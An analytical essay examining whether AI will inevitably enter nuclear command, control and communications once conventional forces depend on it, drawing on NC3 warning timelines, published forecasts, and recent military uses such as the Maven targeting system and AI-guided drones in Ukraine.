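# Whether AI in Nuclear Forces Becomes Culturally Inevitable Once Conventional Weapons Depend on AI

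## Nuclear forces, how they are commanded, and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear forces, meaning the missiles, submarines and aircraft that can deliver nuclear weapons and the people who run them. Each also has a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn leaders of an attack, inform their choices and carry their orders to the weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning mainly software that learns from data, including large language models, is spreading through conventional armed forces. Some analysts argue that it will spread to nuclear forces too, through shared habits, careers and equipment, regardless of anyone's current intentions. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how leaders would decide on a nuclear order and send it.

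Most of the public detail concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that US NC3 has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and congressional budget analysts expect their upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a Russian system of similar age and sprawl, a simpler Chinese one with no Cold War hardware to retrofit, and Indian and Pakistani ones that keep command close to the political centre. Two neighbouring states would have far less time than the American timings below allow.

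### What NC3 does

The U.S. Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, names five essential functions:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and working out how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what;
- adaptive nuclear planning, which means preparing options for using nuclear weapons and revising them as a crisis changes;
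- decision-making conferencing, which puts the president in touch with commanders and advisers;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- managing and directing the forces, which takes in their training, upkeep and deployment.

The last of these takes up most ordinary days. Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the other four would overlap in a crisis, when officers would be short of time and trying to reconcile conflicting reports. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional operations, and the satellites that would carry a nuclear order carry conventional traffic most of the time.

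### From sensor to launch crew

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, an American infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust about one minute after launch. The data go at once to several command centres, including North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses warnings, and US Strategic Command, which would carry out a strike.

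Ground radars detect the missiles later in their flight. This delay matters because American practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, which the Congressional Research Service calls "dual phenomenology". Suppose an infrared sensor raises a false alarm on one event in a thousand, and a radar does the same for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong about the same event only once in a million. The odds are this low only if the errors have unrelated causes. Sunlight can fool a heat sensor without affecting a radar, but a fault in software that handles both feeds could corrupt them together.

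Officers meanwhile hold a series of conference calls. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes early calls to assess the warning data, later ones to coordinate a response as the evidence firms up, and a final one to oversee the sending of orders. Only the president can authorise a nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase containing war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes on a card, then picks a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) think he would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

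The Pentagon's command centre turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to fire the missiles, which cannot be recalled once launched. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for missiles in silos and twelve for those on submarines. The research institute RAND estimated in a 1975 report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), that Minuteman missiles, the American silo-based type, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

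If warheads land thirty minutes after launch and the silo missiles need seven minutes to get clear, the president must decide by about minute twenty-three. Ten minutes of deliberation would leave about thirteen minutes for detection, radar confirmation and the first calls. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could leave only minutes for all of these steps. These figures are open-source estimates, one of them half a century old, and the real procedures are secret.

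A president has to decide within minutes only if he or she wants to fire the silo missiles before the attack destroys them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and in the United States it depends mainly on submarines that an enemy cannot find. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, supporters of the present posture argue that because these forces can survive an attack, a president is not obliged to launch on warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that warning and decision can take eighteen to twenty-eight minutes at most. The lower figure comes from subtracting twelve minutes for submarines to launch, but a hidden submarine does not need to fire before the warheads land. The pressure to hurry therefore depends a good deal on how safe leaders believe their submarines and mobile launchers are.

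### Always and never

This whole system must meet two conflicting demands. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and they must never detonate or launch otherwise. Officers call this the always/never rule. A safeguard for one demand usually weakens the other. Most American nuclear weapons, for example, carry permissive action links, electronic locks that block arming until someone enters the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow things down. A crew without the code could not arm a weapon without authorization, but it also could not carry out a valid order.

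Nuclear surety consists of the rules, tests and inspections that enforce the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, including certification. Before the Pentagon relies on a warning satellite for nuclear purposes, for example, its engineers must show that the satellite will perform exactly as intended, even under attack, and will add no error or ambiguity to the chain of command. Hays doubts that this system will adapt easily as the Pentagon moves towards large constellations of satellites of mixed quality, some of which may supply data for nuclear warning without certification. He asks how anyone could assure surety once learning software helps to merge the satellites' data, but offers no answer. The question is a hard one for anyone who expects nuclear forces to adopt AI as quickly as conventional forces.

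### Written rules and learned ones

Computers have processed air-defence radar data since the 1950s, and much of today's warning software is based on the same idea. Engineers specify a condition, such as a heat signature above a set threshold, and the machine raises an alert when the data meet it. An inspector can read the rule and work out what the system will do. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that security planners have historically preferred such systems for nuclear weapons because the systems' reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

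A learned system gets its rule from examples. In the simplest form, engineers feed it thousands of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The engineers then apply it to new cases. Once training stops, the system can be as repeatable as a rule-based one, but it has no rule that one person wrote and another can check. Confidence in it has to come from testing it on cases that resemble those it will be used on.

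Mishra and Reiner list a shortage of military training data among the general obstacles to military AI. For nuclear warning, developers have no recordings of a real attack, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. They can still draw on data from decades without an attack, on test flights and space launches, and on any number of simulations.

The lack of data on real attacks hurts training, because the model learns the simulators' idea of an attack and a competent enemy would try something else. It hurts testing at least as much. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that a detector misses fewer than one attack in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 real attacks, all of them detected. There are no real attacks to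 test a rule-based tracker on either, but engineers can at least check its equations of ballistic flight on paper. False alarms are easier to measure because there are plenty of non-attacks in peacetime, but the dangerous cases are freak events that nobody has yet recorded.

Loose use of "AI" hides this difference and makes experts seem further apart than they are. Mishra and Reiner write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades, and they include rule-based warning software in that description. In the same month, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, has newer systems in mind, so the two statements differ partly because they define AI differently.

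### Five places where AI could enter

Support work, which includes maintenance, logistics, training and weapon design, is furthest from the decision to launch. A typical example is software that predicts from past breakdowns which part is likely to fail next, so technicians can replace it early. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in behind-the-scenes work such as warhead design and weapon safety, and thinks the risk there is small. A bad prediction can still put a missile out of service, but people have time to find the mistake.

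AI could also enter through early warning. NORAD's Pathfinder tool merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, according to Mishra and Reiner, the data sat in separate systems and operators could not see the whole. But merging data could weaken the two-sensor rule. If one learned model processes both the infrared and the radar data before a human sees either, a single mistake by the model can look like agreement between two sensors.

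For planning and advice, command centres already use software that helps prepare and compare options and lays out their consequences for leaders under time pressure. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate and re-rank strike options continuously as new intelligence comes in. A person would still choose, but from options drawn up by software and with perhaps ten minutes to question them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own evidence or training, is a particular danger under such stress.

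Delivery vehicles are the missiles, aircraft and undersea craft that carry the warheads. An ordinary ballistic missile leaves little for AI to do, since its course is largely settled within minutes of launch. Russia's Poseidon, however, is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and it would have to steer itself for much of the voyage without reliable contact with its commanders. How far its software learns from data is not public. Software in a delivery vehicle is closer to launch than software that gives advice, because it controls an actual weapon, possibly for days.

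Launch authority is the last place AI could enter, and the one most people picture. A machine would decide to fire, or would fire based on its own analysis of warning data with no human able to stop it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which could transmit launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, came close to this with older technology, but it is generally thought to have left the final step to officers in a bunker. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the system can carry out a given step.

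How close an AI system is to the launch decision is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Hays's highest risk class includes both strikes without human authorisation and threat assessment by opaque models that shorten the time humans have to decide. That seems right, because a president with only minutes to decide knows only what the warning system shows about the attack, and a false picture could determine the outcome as firmly as a machine able to launch on its own.

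So "AI in nuclear forces" means something different at each of the five places. The phrase covers both a navy that predicts pump failures with a neural network and a state that lets software order retaliation, but evidence about the first is very weak evidence about the second. The sections below therefore name each use they discuss.

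## What the claim of cultural inevitability says

Cultural inevitability is the claim that shared military beliefs and habits would bring AI into nuclear forces even without a strategic need for it. Journalists, scholars and former officials have published pieces of an argument for this, but nobody seems to have set out the whole. What follows is a reconstruction with four premises:

1. Conventional dominance: a country's conventional forces become AI-dominated, meaning that they could not fight at their normal pace or scale if someone switched their AI systems off.
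2. Changed professional norms: officers come to regard reliance on AI as ordinary competence, so a colleague who works without it looks careless or out of date.
3. Transfer: that norm, or the systems that embody it, passes into nuclear forces.
4. No lasting barrier: nothing specific to nuclear forces, such as certification rules or a promise of human control, keeps AI out for good.

The conclusion is that nuclear forces adopt AI.

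The claim is that nuclear forces would adopt AI because their staff had grown used to it in conventional forces. For example, an officer who has spent fifteen years with software that sorts intelligence and drafts plans might move to a nuclear command centre, find the staff comparing reports by hand, and ask for the tools she is used to. Her superiors, who had the same training, would see nothing odd in the request. The engineers who certify the system might resist for a while, but they would eventually retire. This explanation is cultural because it doesn't depend on anyone fearing a rival or thinking the nuclear force is doing its job badly.

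AI can spread from conventional to nuclear forces through equipment as well as through people. If the two forces share a network, AI that the army installs for its own purposes may reach nuclear staff who never asked for it. This route is only partly cultural, since it would exist even if officers disliked AI.

The claim of inevitability is hard to establish because it depends on four premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Being 95% sure of the conclusion by this route would require being almost 99% sure at every step. Nuclear forces could still adopt AI for some other reason, so the overall chance that they adopt it may be higher than 41%.

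### The nearest published versions

In his 2023 Atlantic article *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen comes close to making the full argument. He thinks that if AI performed well for a decade or more, leaders might let it run nuclear command and control in a crisis. He wants governments to act before success in conventional war makes the use of AI "too tempting". But he rejects the claim that no barrier can last. He thinks a treaty could establish a strong taboo, though inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, and he points to the cuts in nuclear weapons that American and Soviet leaders agreed in the early 1990s. He also expects that a visible AI failure, such as a stock-market crash, would set the process back. Some of his reasons are not cultural. He argues that any country that automates will push others to follow, and he reports a wargame by Jacquelyn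 Schneider in which players who feared losing contact with their forces often wanted to automate launch.

In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a Politico article, Hirsch (2025) argues that modern war is making the US military increasingly likely to depend on AI, and that this dependence could eventually extend even to the decision to launch nuclear weapons. He attributes this to military demands, not habit, and lists the need for speed, drone swarms, the volume of intelligence and competition with China and Russia. In *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, Al-Sibai reports fears of a "slippery slope" that could end with AI holding the power to launch, or with leaders so reliant on its advice that they launch when it recommends doing so. The second outcome would require no change in anyone's formal authority.

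The word "inevitable" became common in this debate largely because of a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025. The journalist Matthew Gault asked about a dozen of the experts about AI, and Wired, which published his report in August, summed up their view as "when, not if". In *Which Way to Armageddon?*, published in his own newsletter, Angry Planet, Gault recalls that they considered the mixing of AI and nuclear weapons inevitable and probably already under way. Mallory Stewart, who had been assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, saw it as a fait accompli but was less sure what it meant. Gault spoke to too few people to show what nuclear experts in general think, and he gives few of their reasons.

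Klare (2020) describes the equipment route in *'Skynet' Revisited*. He writes that the Pentagon intends to give automated command networks to conventional forces first and merge them with nuclear networks over time. He expects humans to keep the final authority to launch, while machines do most of the judging of an enemy's intentions and narrowing of possible responses. But he attributes the drive for automation largely to faster weapons and cyberattacks, so his argument is mainly about strategic pressure.

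In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) holds that the question is less whether nuclear states will adopt AI than "by whom, when, and to what degree". He imagines a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States rushes an AI advisory system into service for non-lethal work such as logistics and energy management. Less than 90 minutes after a collision at sea, the same system recommends a limited nuclear strike. China has fielded a similar system, partly because it was impressed by how other countries' AI performed in battle and partly because it feared losing its lead. The story shows how software could drift from support work to nuclear advice without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear forces, though as fiction it is not evidence of what would happen.

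These versions barely address changed professional norms, the most cultural of the premises. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study of US military research funding, comes closer to addressing them when it examines the Pentagon's calls for proposals. One call from 2020 presented a race to deploy AI as a fact, whether or not AI confers power. Another cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads when, according to the study, none had got beyond limited trials. Officials who believe in AI on such thin evidence will probably keep funding it, which is how a cultural cause would operate, but they are not the people who run missiles and submarines.

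In 2019 Shanahan, the officer who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, flatly rejected an automated launch system that two analysts had just proposed. Klare quotes him as saying that nobody was a stronger proponent of AI across the department, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. This is weak evidence against the claim that acceptance of AI carries over from conventional to nuclear forces, because Shanahan made his career before AI was common. Officers who have never worked without it may not share his hesitation.

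### Is the claim too vague to test?

Stewart's uncertainty raises the objection that "mixing" and "inevitable" could mean almost anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin observes that nuclear staff almost certainly write reports with word processors that use AI to complete their words. If this counts as mixing, the claim made by the experts in Chicago was already true when they made it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention a more serious use, the cybersecurity of NC3, although they think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority. Lin considers using AI in the decision to launch absurd on its face. The claim that AI in nuclear forces is inevitable can therefore seem obvious or outrageous, depending on which of these uses the reader has in mind.

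In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recommend avoiding the term "AI" in such debates as far as possible. They go through military systems from intelligence processing to office paperwork and argue that an objection to one type will not always apply to another. They also quote Scharre's remark that AI is less like railroads or airplanes than like electricity, which has many applications. If that comparison is right, it would be more useful to predict what AI will do in nuclear forces than to predict only that it will enter them.

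Vague wording can also make the opposite claim hard to disprove. Lin describes a chain of command in which AI does everything from reading the sensors to giving the leader a confident recommendation. A government with such a system could truthfully say it had kept a human in the loop, and the experts in Chicago could also truthfully say their forecast had come true.

The objection is valid against the slogan, but more careful wording can answer it. A testable version of the claim would specify one of the five uses, the states covered and a threshold. One such version is that at least one nuclear state will rely on learned software to assess missile warnings so heavily that its officers could not do the job at normal speed without it. Some analysts already divide their forecasts this way. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* rates AI advice to leaders as highly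 likely and further systems that fire nuclear weapons autonomously as unlikely, with some doubt about North Korea.

### Three claims that resemble it

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies adjust to it. On this view, nuclear forces would adopt AI because it exists and works, whatever officers believe. Historians of technology have long resisted determinism. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie traced the guidance of nuclear missiles through successive weapons and argued that their growing accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the historian Alex Roland, who holds that people choose twice, once when they invent a weapon and again when they adopt it. The claim of cultural inevitability is compatible with Roland's point, since it allows that people choose but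 adds that officers with a certain upbringing will all choose the same way.

In an argument from competitive necessity, the cause lies outside the organisation. A state adopts AI because a rival would otherwise gain an advantage, even if its own officers dislike the result. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and arms control in the US government, makes this kind of argument in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026). He considers more automation in weapons inevitable because of the dominance it brings, and he wants AI throughout NC3. But he would keep the initial decision to use nuclear weapons with the president, since automating it would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit. He can make this exception because his forecast depends on the expected benefit of each use, whereas a forecast based on habit would not obviously allow it.

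The claim that adoption is likely is the weakest of these. A forecaster can believe it without having a particular cause in mind, and can be right for reasons unrelated to culture.

All of these views can predict the same adoption, so the differences show only when one asks what would happen if circumstances changed.

| Claim | What brings AI in | If no rival threatened the arsenal | If officers still distrusted AI |
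|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural inevitability | Shared habits and beliefs | Adoption anyway | No adoption |
| Technological determinism | Technology that exists and works | Adoption anyway | Adoption anyway |
| Competitive necessity | Fear of a rival's advantage | No adoption | Adoption on leaders' orders |
| Mere likelihood | No particular cause | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction |

Real cases would be less clear-cut than the cells. For instance, officers' distrust might delay an order from above for years, and a shared network could bring AI in despite that distrust.

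### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The claim that adoption will happen by some date is an ordinary forecast. If someone predicts that a nuclear state will use learned software in missile warning by 2040, and none does by the end of that year, the forecast was wrong. This is hard to check. Lin notes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command, so it might be impossible to show that the forecast was wrong until the archives open. Even a correct forecast would not show whether anyone could have stopped the adoption.

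Most of the writers above believe something closer to a conditional claim, that AI will enter nuclear forces unless someone prevents it. Shanahan thinks that states will become more likely to put AI directly into NC3 if no international agreements or norms limit it, and that its use in neighbouring systems is all but certain. Andersen calls for a treaty, which makes sense only if prevention can work. The conditional claim would be refuted by a country where AI dominates the conventional forces, officers take it for granted and nobody restricts its nuclear use, yet the nuclear forces do without it. A successful ban would not refute the claim, because the claim allows for prevention.

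Whenever a country does not adopt AI in its nuclear forces, a defender of the claim can afterward find something that "prevented" it, perhaps a budget cut or a cautious general. The claim can be tested only if the defender says in advance what counts as prevention. Treaties, laws and formal certification rules seem reasonable to include. Lack of interest should not count, because the claim is that officers used to AI in conventional weapons would be interested in using it in nuclear forces.

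"Nobody can prevent it" is the strongest version of the claim. It is also the version that the premise of no lasting barrier supports, at least for a country that already depends on AI in conventional war. It would be refuted for a given use if even one such country tried to keep AI out of that use and succeeded. The test needs a time limit, because otherwise a defender of the claim can always reply that the barrier has not fallen yet. Fifty years is a fair limit because it is longer than almost any military career, so almost everyone who learned the old habits would have left.

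Hardly any of the published versions go this far. If the premise is only that barriers fall when nobody maintains them, the argument shows only that AI will enter nuclear forces unless someone prevents it. Some writers reject even this weaker claim for the launch decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives, or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That is plausible for formal authority, but a leader's own judgement could still depend on an AI system's account of the attack.

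### Two invented states

Suppose a country called Arden has missile submarines that no enemy can find and conventional forces dominated by AI. Its officers move between conventional and nuclear posts, and all of them grew up with AI. For fifty years, its missile-warning centres use no machine-learning software.

If Arden had deliberately kept AI out of warning, that would refute the claim that nobody can prevent adoption there. The "unless" version would survive if a law forbade learned software in warning centres, but it would fail if no rule stood in the way and the officers simply saw no use for the software. In that second case, the idea that habits acquired in conventional war carry over by themselves would fail too. The claim about support work could still hold, because Arden could still use AI to maintain its submarines.

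Arden is a plausible case. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expected that states confident in their ability to retaliate would see fewer advantages in automation. They also thought the destructive power of nuclear weapons gives military organisations a strong bias towards human control, but they were less confident that this bias is enough, given the safety record of nuclear forces.

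Establishing that Arden has kept AI out of its nuclear forces is harder than it looks. Shanahan warns that people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems is shaping what they see. Arden's warning officers might read a daily intelligence summary written by the army's software, and its description of a hostile neighbour might make them readier to believe an alarm. One possible test is whether their assessment of an attack would change, or take longer, if someone switched off every learned system that feeds into it. By this test, Arden may have adopted AI in warning decades ago without noticing, though an outsider would have trouble running it.

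In a hypothetical country called Brava, officers distrust AI and the conventional forces barely use it. A neighbouring rival adds machine-learning software to its missile warning system. Brava's leaders fear that they would have to decide more slowly than the enemy, so they order the same kind of software for their own system. They would not have done this if the rival had held back.

Brava's nuclear forces have adopted AI, as the argument concludes, but without conventional dominance or changed professional norms. A count of adopting states would include Brava, so it cannot confirm cultural inevitability by itself. The order of events is better evidence. If culture is the cause, a country should adopt AI in its nuclear forces after its own conventional forces have come to depend on AI, and probably after officers with the new habits have reached senior posts. If rivalry is the cause, the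 country should adopt it soon after a rival does, whether or not its own conventional forces depend on AI.

Even then, imitation cannot explain why Brava's neighbour adopted AI first. If the neighbour did so out of habit, culture explains its decision and rivalry explains Brava's, so an account that mentioned only one of these causes would be wrong about one of the two countries. Beliefs can also shape the rivalry. Brava's leaders assumed that a faster warning system would give the enemy an advantage, and they may have had no better evidence for this than Pentagon officials had in 2020, when they wrote of an AI race without settling whether AI confers power.

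## How much AI conventional and nuclear forces use today

The argument for cultural inevitability starts from AI-dominated conventional forces, meaning ones that could not keep up their normal pace or scale without AI. The likeliest example is the American force that went to war with Iran alongside Israel on 28 February 2026.

### Targeting in the Iran war

American staff chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sorts intelligence and helps turn it into target lists. The Pentagon has been developing Maven since 2017, mostly with computer vision, AI that identifies objects in images. More recently, it has also included large language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

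*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler, a former army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, cites a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official who said that staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, and that computer vision raised this to 1,000 and Claude to 5,000.

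Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. That is more than three times what staff could supposedly process without AI, but only about 7% of what they could process with Claude. So AI seems to have removed a real limit, and something else then became the constraint, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. The figures need some caution because the official's agency has a large stake in Maven, and because they don't show how many people did the work before and after.

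Steckler doubts that the extra speed achieved much, and compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties without winning. Speed can also do harm when the intelligence is wrong. An air strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, by Steckler's figure, and is under formal investigation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

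Outsiders therefore cannot say whether Maven proposed the school as a target, passed on old data about it, or had nothing to do with the strike. Old data can lead to deadly strikes even when no AI is involved. But Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in one 24-hour period of the war, or about one every minute and a half. Even with many teams working at once, that pace leaves little time to check how old a record is.

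### Ukraine and Israel

Drones have caused about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to Reuters figures in Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*. Most of the drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera, so the figure doesn't show that the war depends on AI. AI mainly helps in the last stretch of the flight, by keeping the drone heading for the target the pilot has already chosen if jamming cuts the link.

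Steckler cites a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that lost the software would need roughly five times as many drones to get the same number through. It could instead use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, as many Ukrainian drones now do. Enemy jammers cannot affect the cable, and it needs no AI. Every Ukrainian system still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that sells AI guidance modules for $300 each, described the state of drone swarming in January 2026 as "overstated".

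Israel's best-known uses of AI are closer to Maven. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, Israel was relying on AI to choose targets two years before the war on Iran, and human analysts would have struggled to choose as many.

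### "AI-first" on paper

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has issued an AI strategy that orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force in every component. He writes that this means reinventing how the military operates, not just adding AI to existing routines. In the autumn of 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for robots and drones, the first new four-star command since Space Command in 2019. Ordinary staff also have AI through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. OpenAI says roughly 3 million people use it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

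Other parts of the Pentagon are at a much earlier stage. Air Force Materiel Command develops, tests and maintains the service's equipment. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes a plan, dated 1 September 2026, that gives the command about six months to list its data, its AI uses and its workforce's skills. Training and new tools come in later phases. Until the command has listed its AI uses, it probably cannot tell what would stop working without them.

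Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical limits, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and the time commanders need to approve each use of force. The political obstacles include disputes with suppliers. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for certain surveillance and autonomous weapons tasks, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August that the administration had retaliated illegally.

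Drones are Steckler's main example. In 2006 an American brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander said that this raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army did not build on the idea until 2014, when it began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. It named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

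A later programme, Replicator, promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were flying munitions of a single type, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Commanders can also delay the use of AI software. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about relying on it in combat.

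The Shadow was a remotely controlled aircraft, so its history is better evidence of how the Army handles unfamiliar machines than of how it handles AI as such. Steckler accepts that software is easier to build and spread than drones, but expects it to face many of the same obstacles. He thinks a total war with a country like China would remove most of them. Ukraine, for example, cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The Pentagon has already weakened one obstacle in peacetime by ordering a staff cut of nearly 74% at its testing office in May 2025.

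### Is any force AI-dominated?

American targeting in Iran may well pass the test. If the intelligence official's figures are right, the same staff without AI would have had to slow the campaign to less than a third of its actual pace. A much larger staff might have kept up, but no commander can add thousands of trained analysts in the middle of a war. Israeli targeting in Gaza may pass too, if +972 Magazine's account is accurate.

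The premise that AI dominates conventional forces is false today for any armed force as a whole, though it is probably true of one function in one or two countries. With Maven switched off, American ships would still sail, tanker aircraft would still refuel bombers, and infantry would fight much as before. Steckler concludes that AI has not changed the nature of how America fights. Without AI, Ukraine would lose many more drones, but its pilots could still fly them.

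This could change without any dramatic new system, because people's sense of a normal pace shifts. A planner whose first war was in Iran may think of 340 targets a day as normal, and so see the old pace as a breakdown. Better models alone would not bring this change to a whole force, since most of the obstacles Steckler describes are in organisations and factories. But the argument for cultural inevitability may hold even if only part of the force changes. Intelligence analysts and strike planners now depend on AI the most, and their work is closer to nuclear warning and planning than an infantry officer's or a drone pilot's is.

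### What American nuclear forces have

For nuclear forces, it helps to separate AI systems already in use from those that are only funded, planned, or alleged by outsiders. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gathers a large public record on the three countries, but many of its entries describe what AI could do. For instance, the summary lists China's DF-26 missile among systems with AI-related functions such as precision guidance, but the detailed entry says only that AI would improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships.

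#### Support

American nuclear forces already use AI in support work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, uses it in modelling and simulation. Its published strategy also covers using AI to design parts, compare inspection data with simulations, and monitor ageing weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models for purposes including nuclear weapons security. Saalman reports that the Air Force uses drones to scan the surface of B-52 bombers for maintenance.

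Another supporting use of AI is protecting NC3 networks from hackers. Cotton, the Air Force general who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that he wanted AI to help staff notice intruders and respond in time. His command was already running a pilot project, at Congress's direction, to improve monitoring of the networks. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon but that the cybersecurity work was continuing. They said the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

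Some officers want AI to help transmit nuclear orders. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said on a panel that AI should find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*). He argued that a human operator could not tell which of a hundred possible paths an enemy had compromised. This is only a proposal. A mistake in what looks like network maintenance could delay a valid launch order, which would break the "always" half of the always/never rule.

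#### Warning

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and it describes AI that would better process and check the data as a future development. NORAD's Pathfinder tool already merges data from many sensors. There is no public information on whether any machine-learning system helps officers judge that a missile attack is under way.

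The firm Rhombus Power tries to forecast what a rival will do days or weeks ahead, before there are missiles in flight for satellites and radars to detect. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the company has won a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. It also cites a trade magazine as saying that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises Rhombus, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security apparatus did.

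Rhombus's main product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate, leaving about 7,000 wrong, or 19 a day. The New Republic says this 78% success rate may be too low for starting a nuclear conflict. A bigger problem is that the rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Someone who forecast every morning that North Korea would not launch a missile that day would be right far more than 78% of the time, but the forecasts would be useless.

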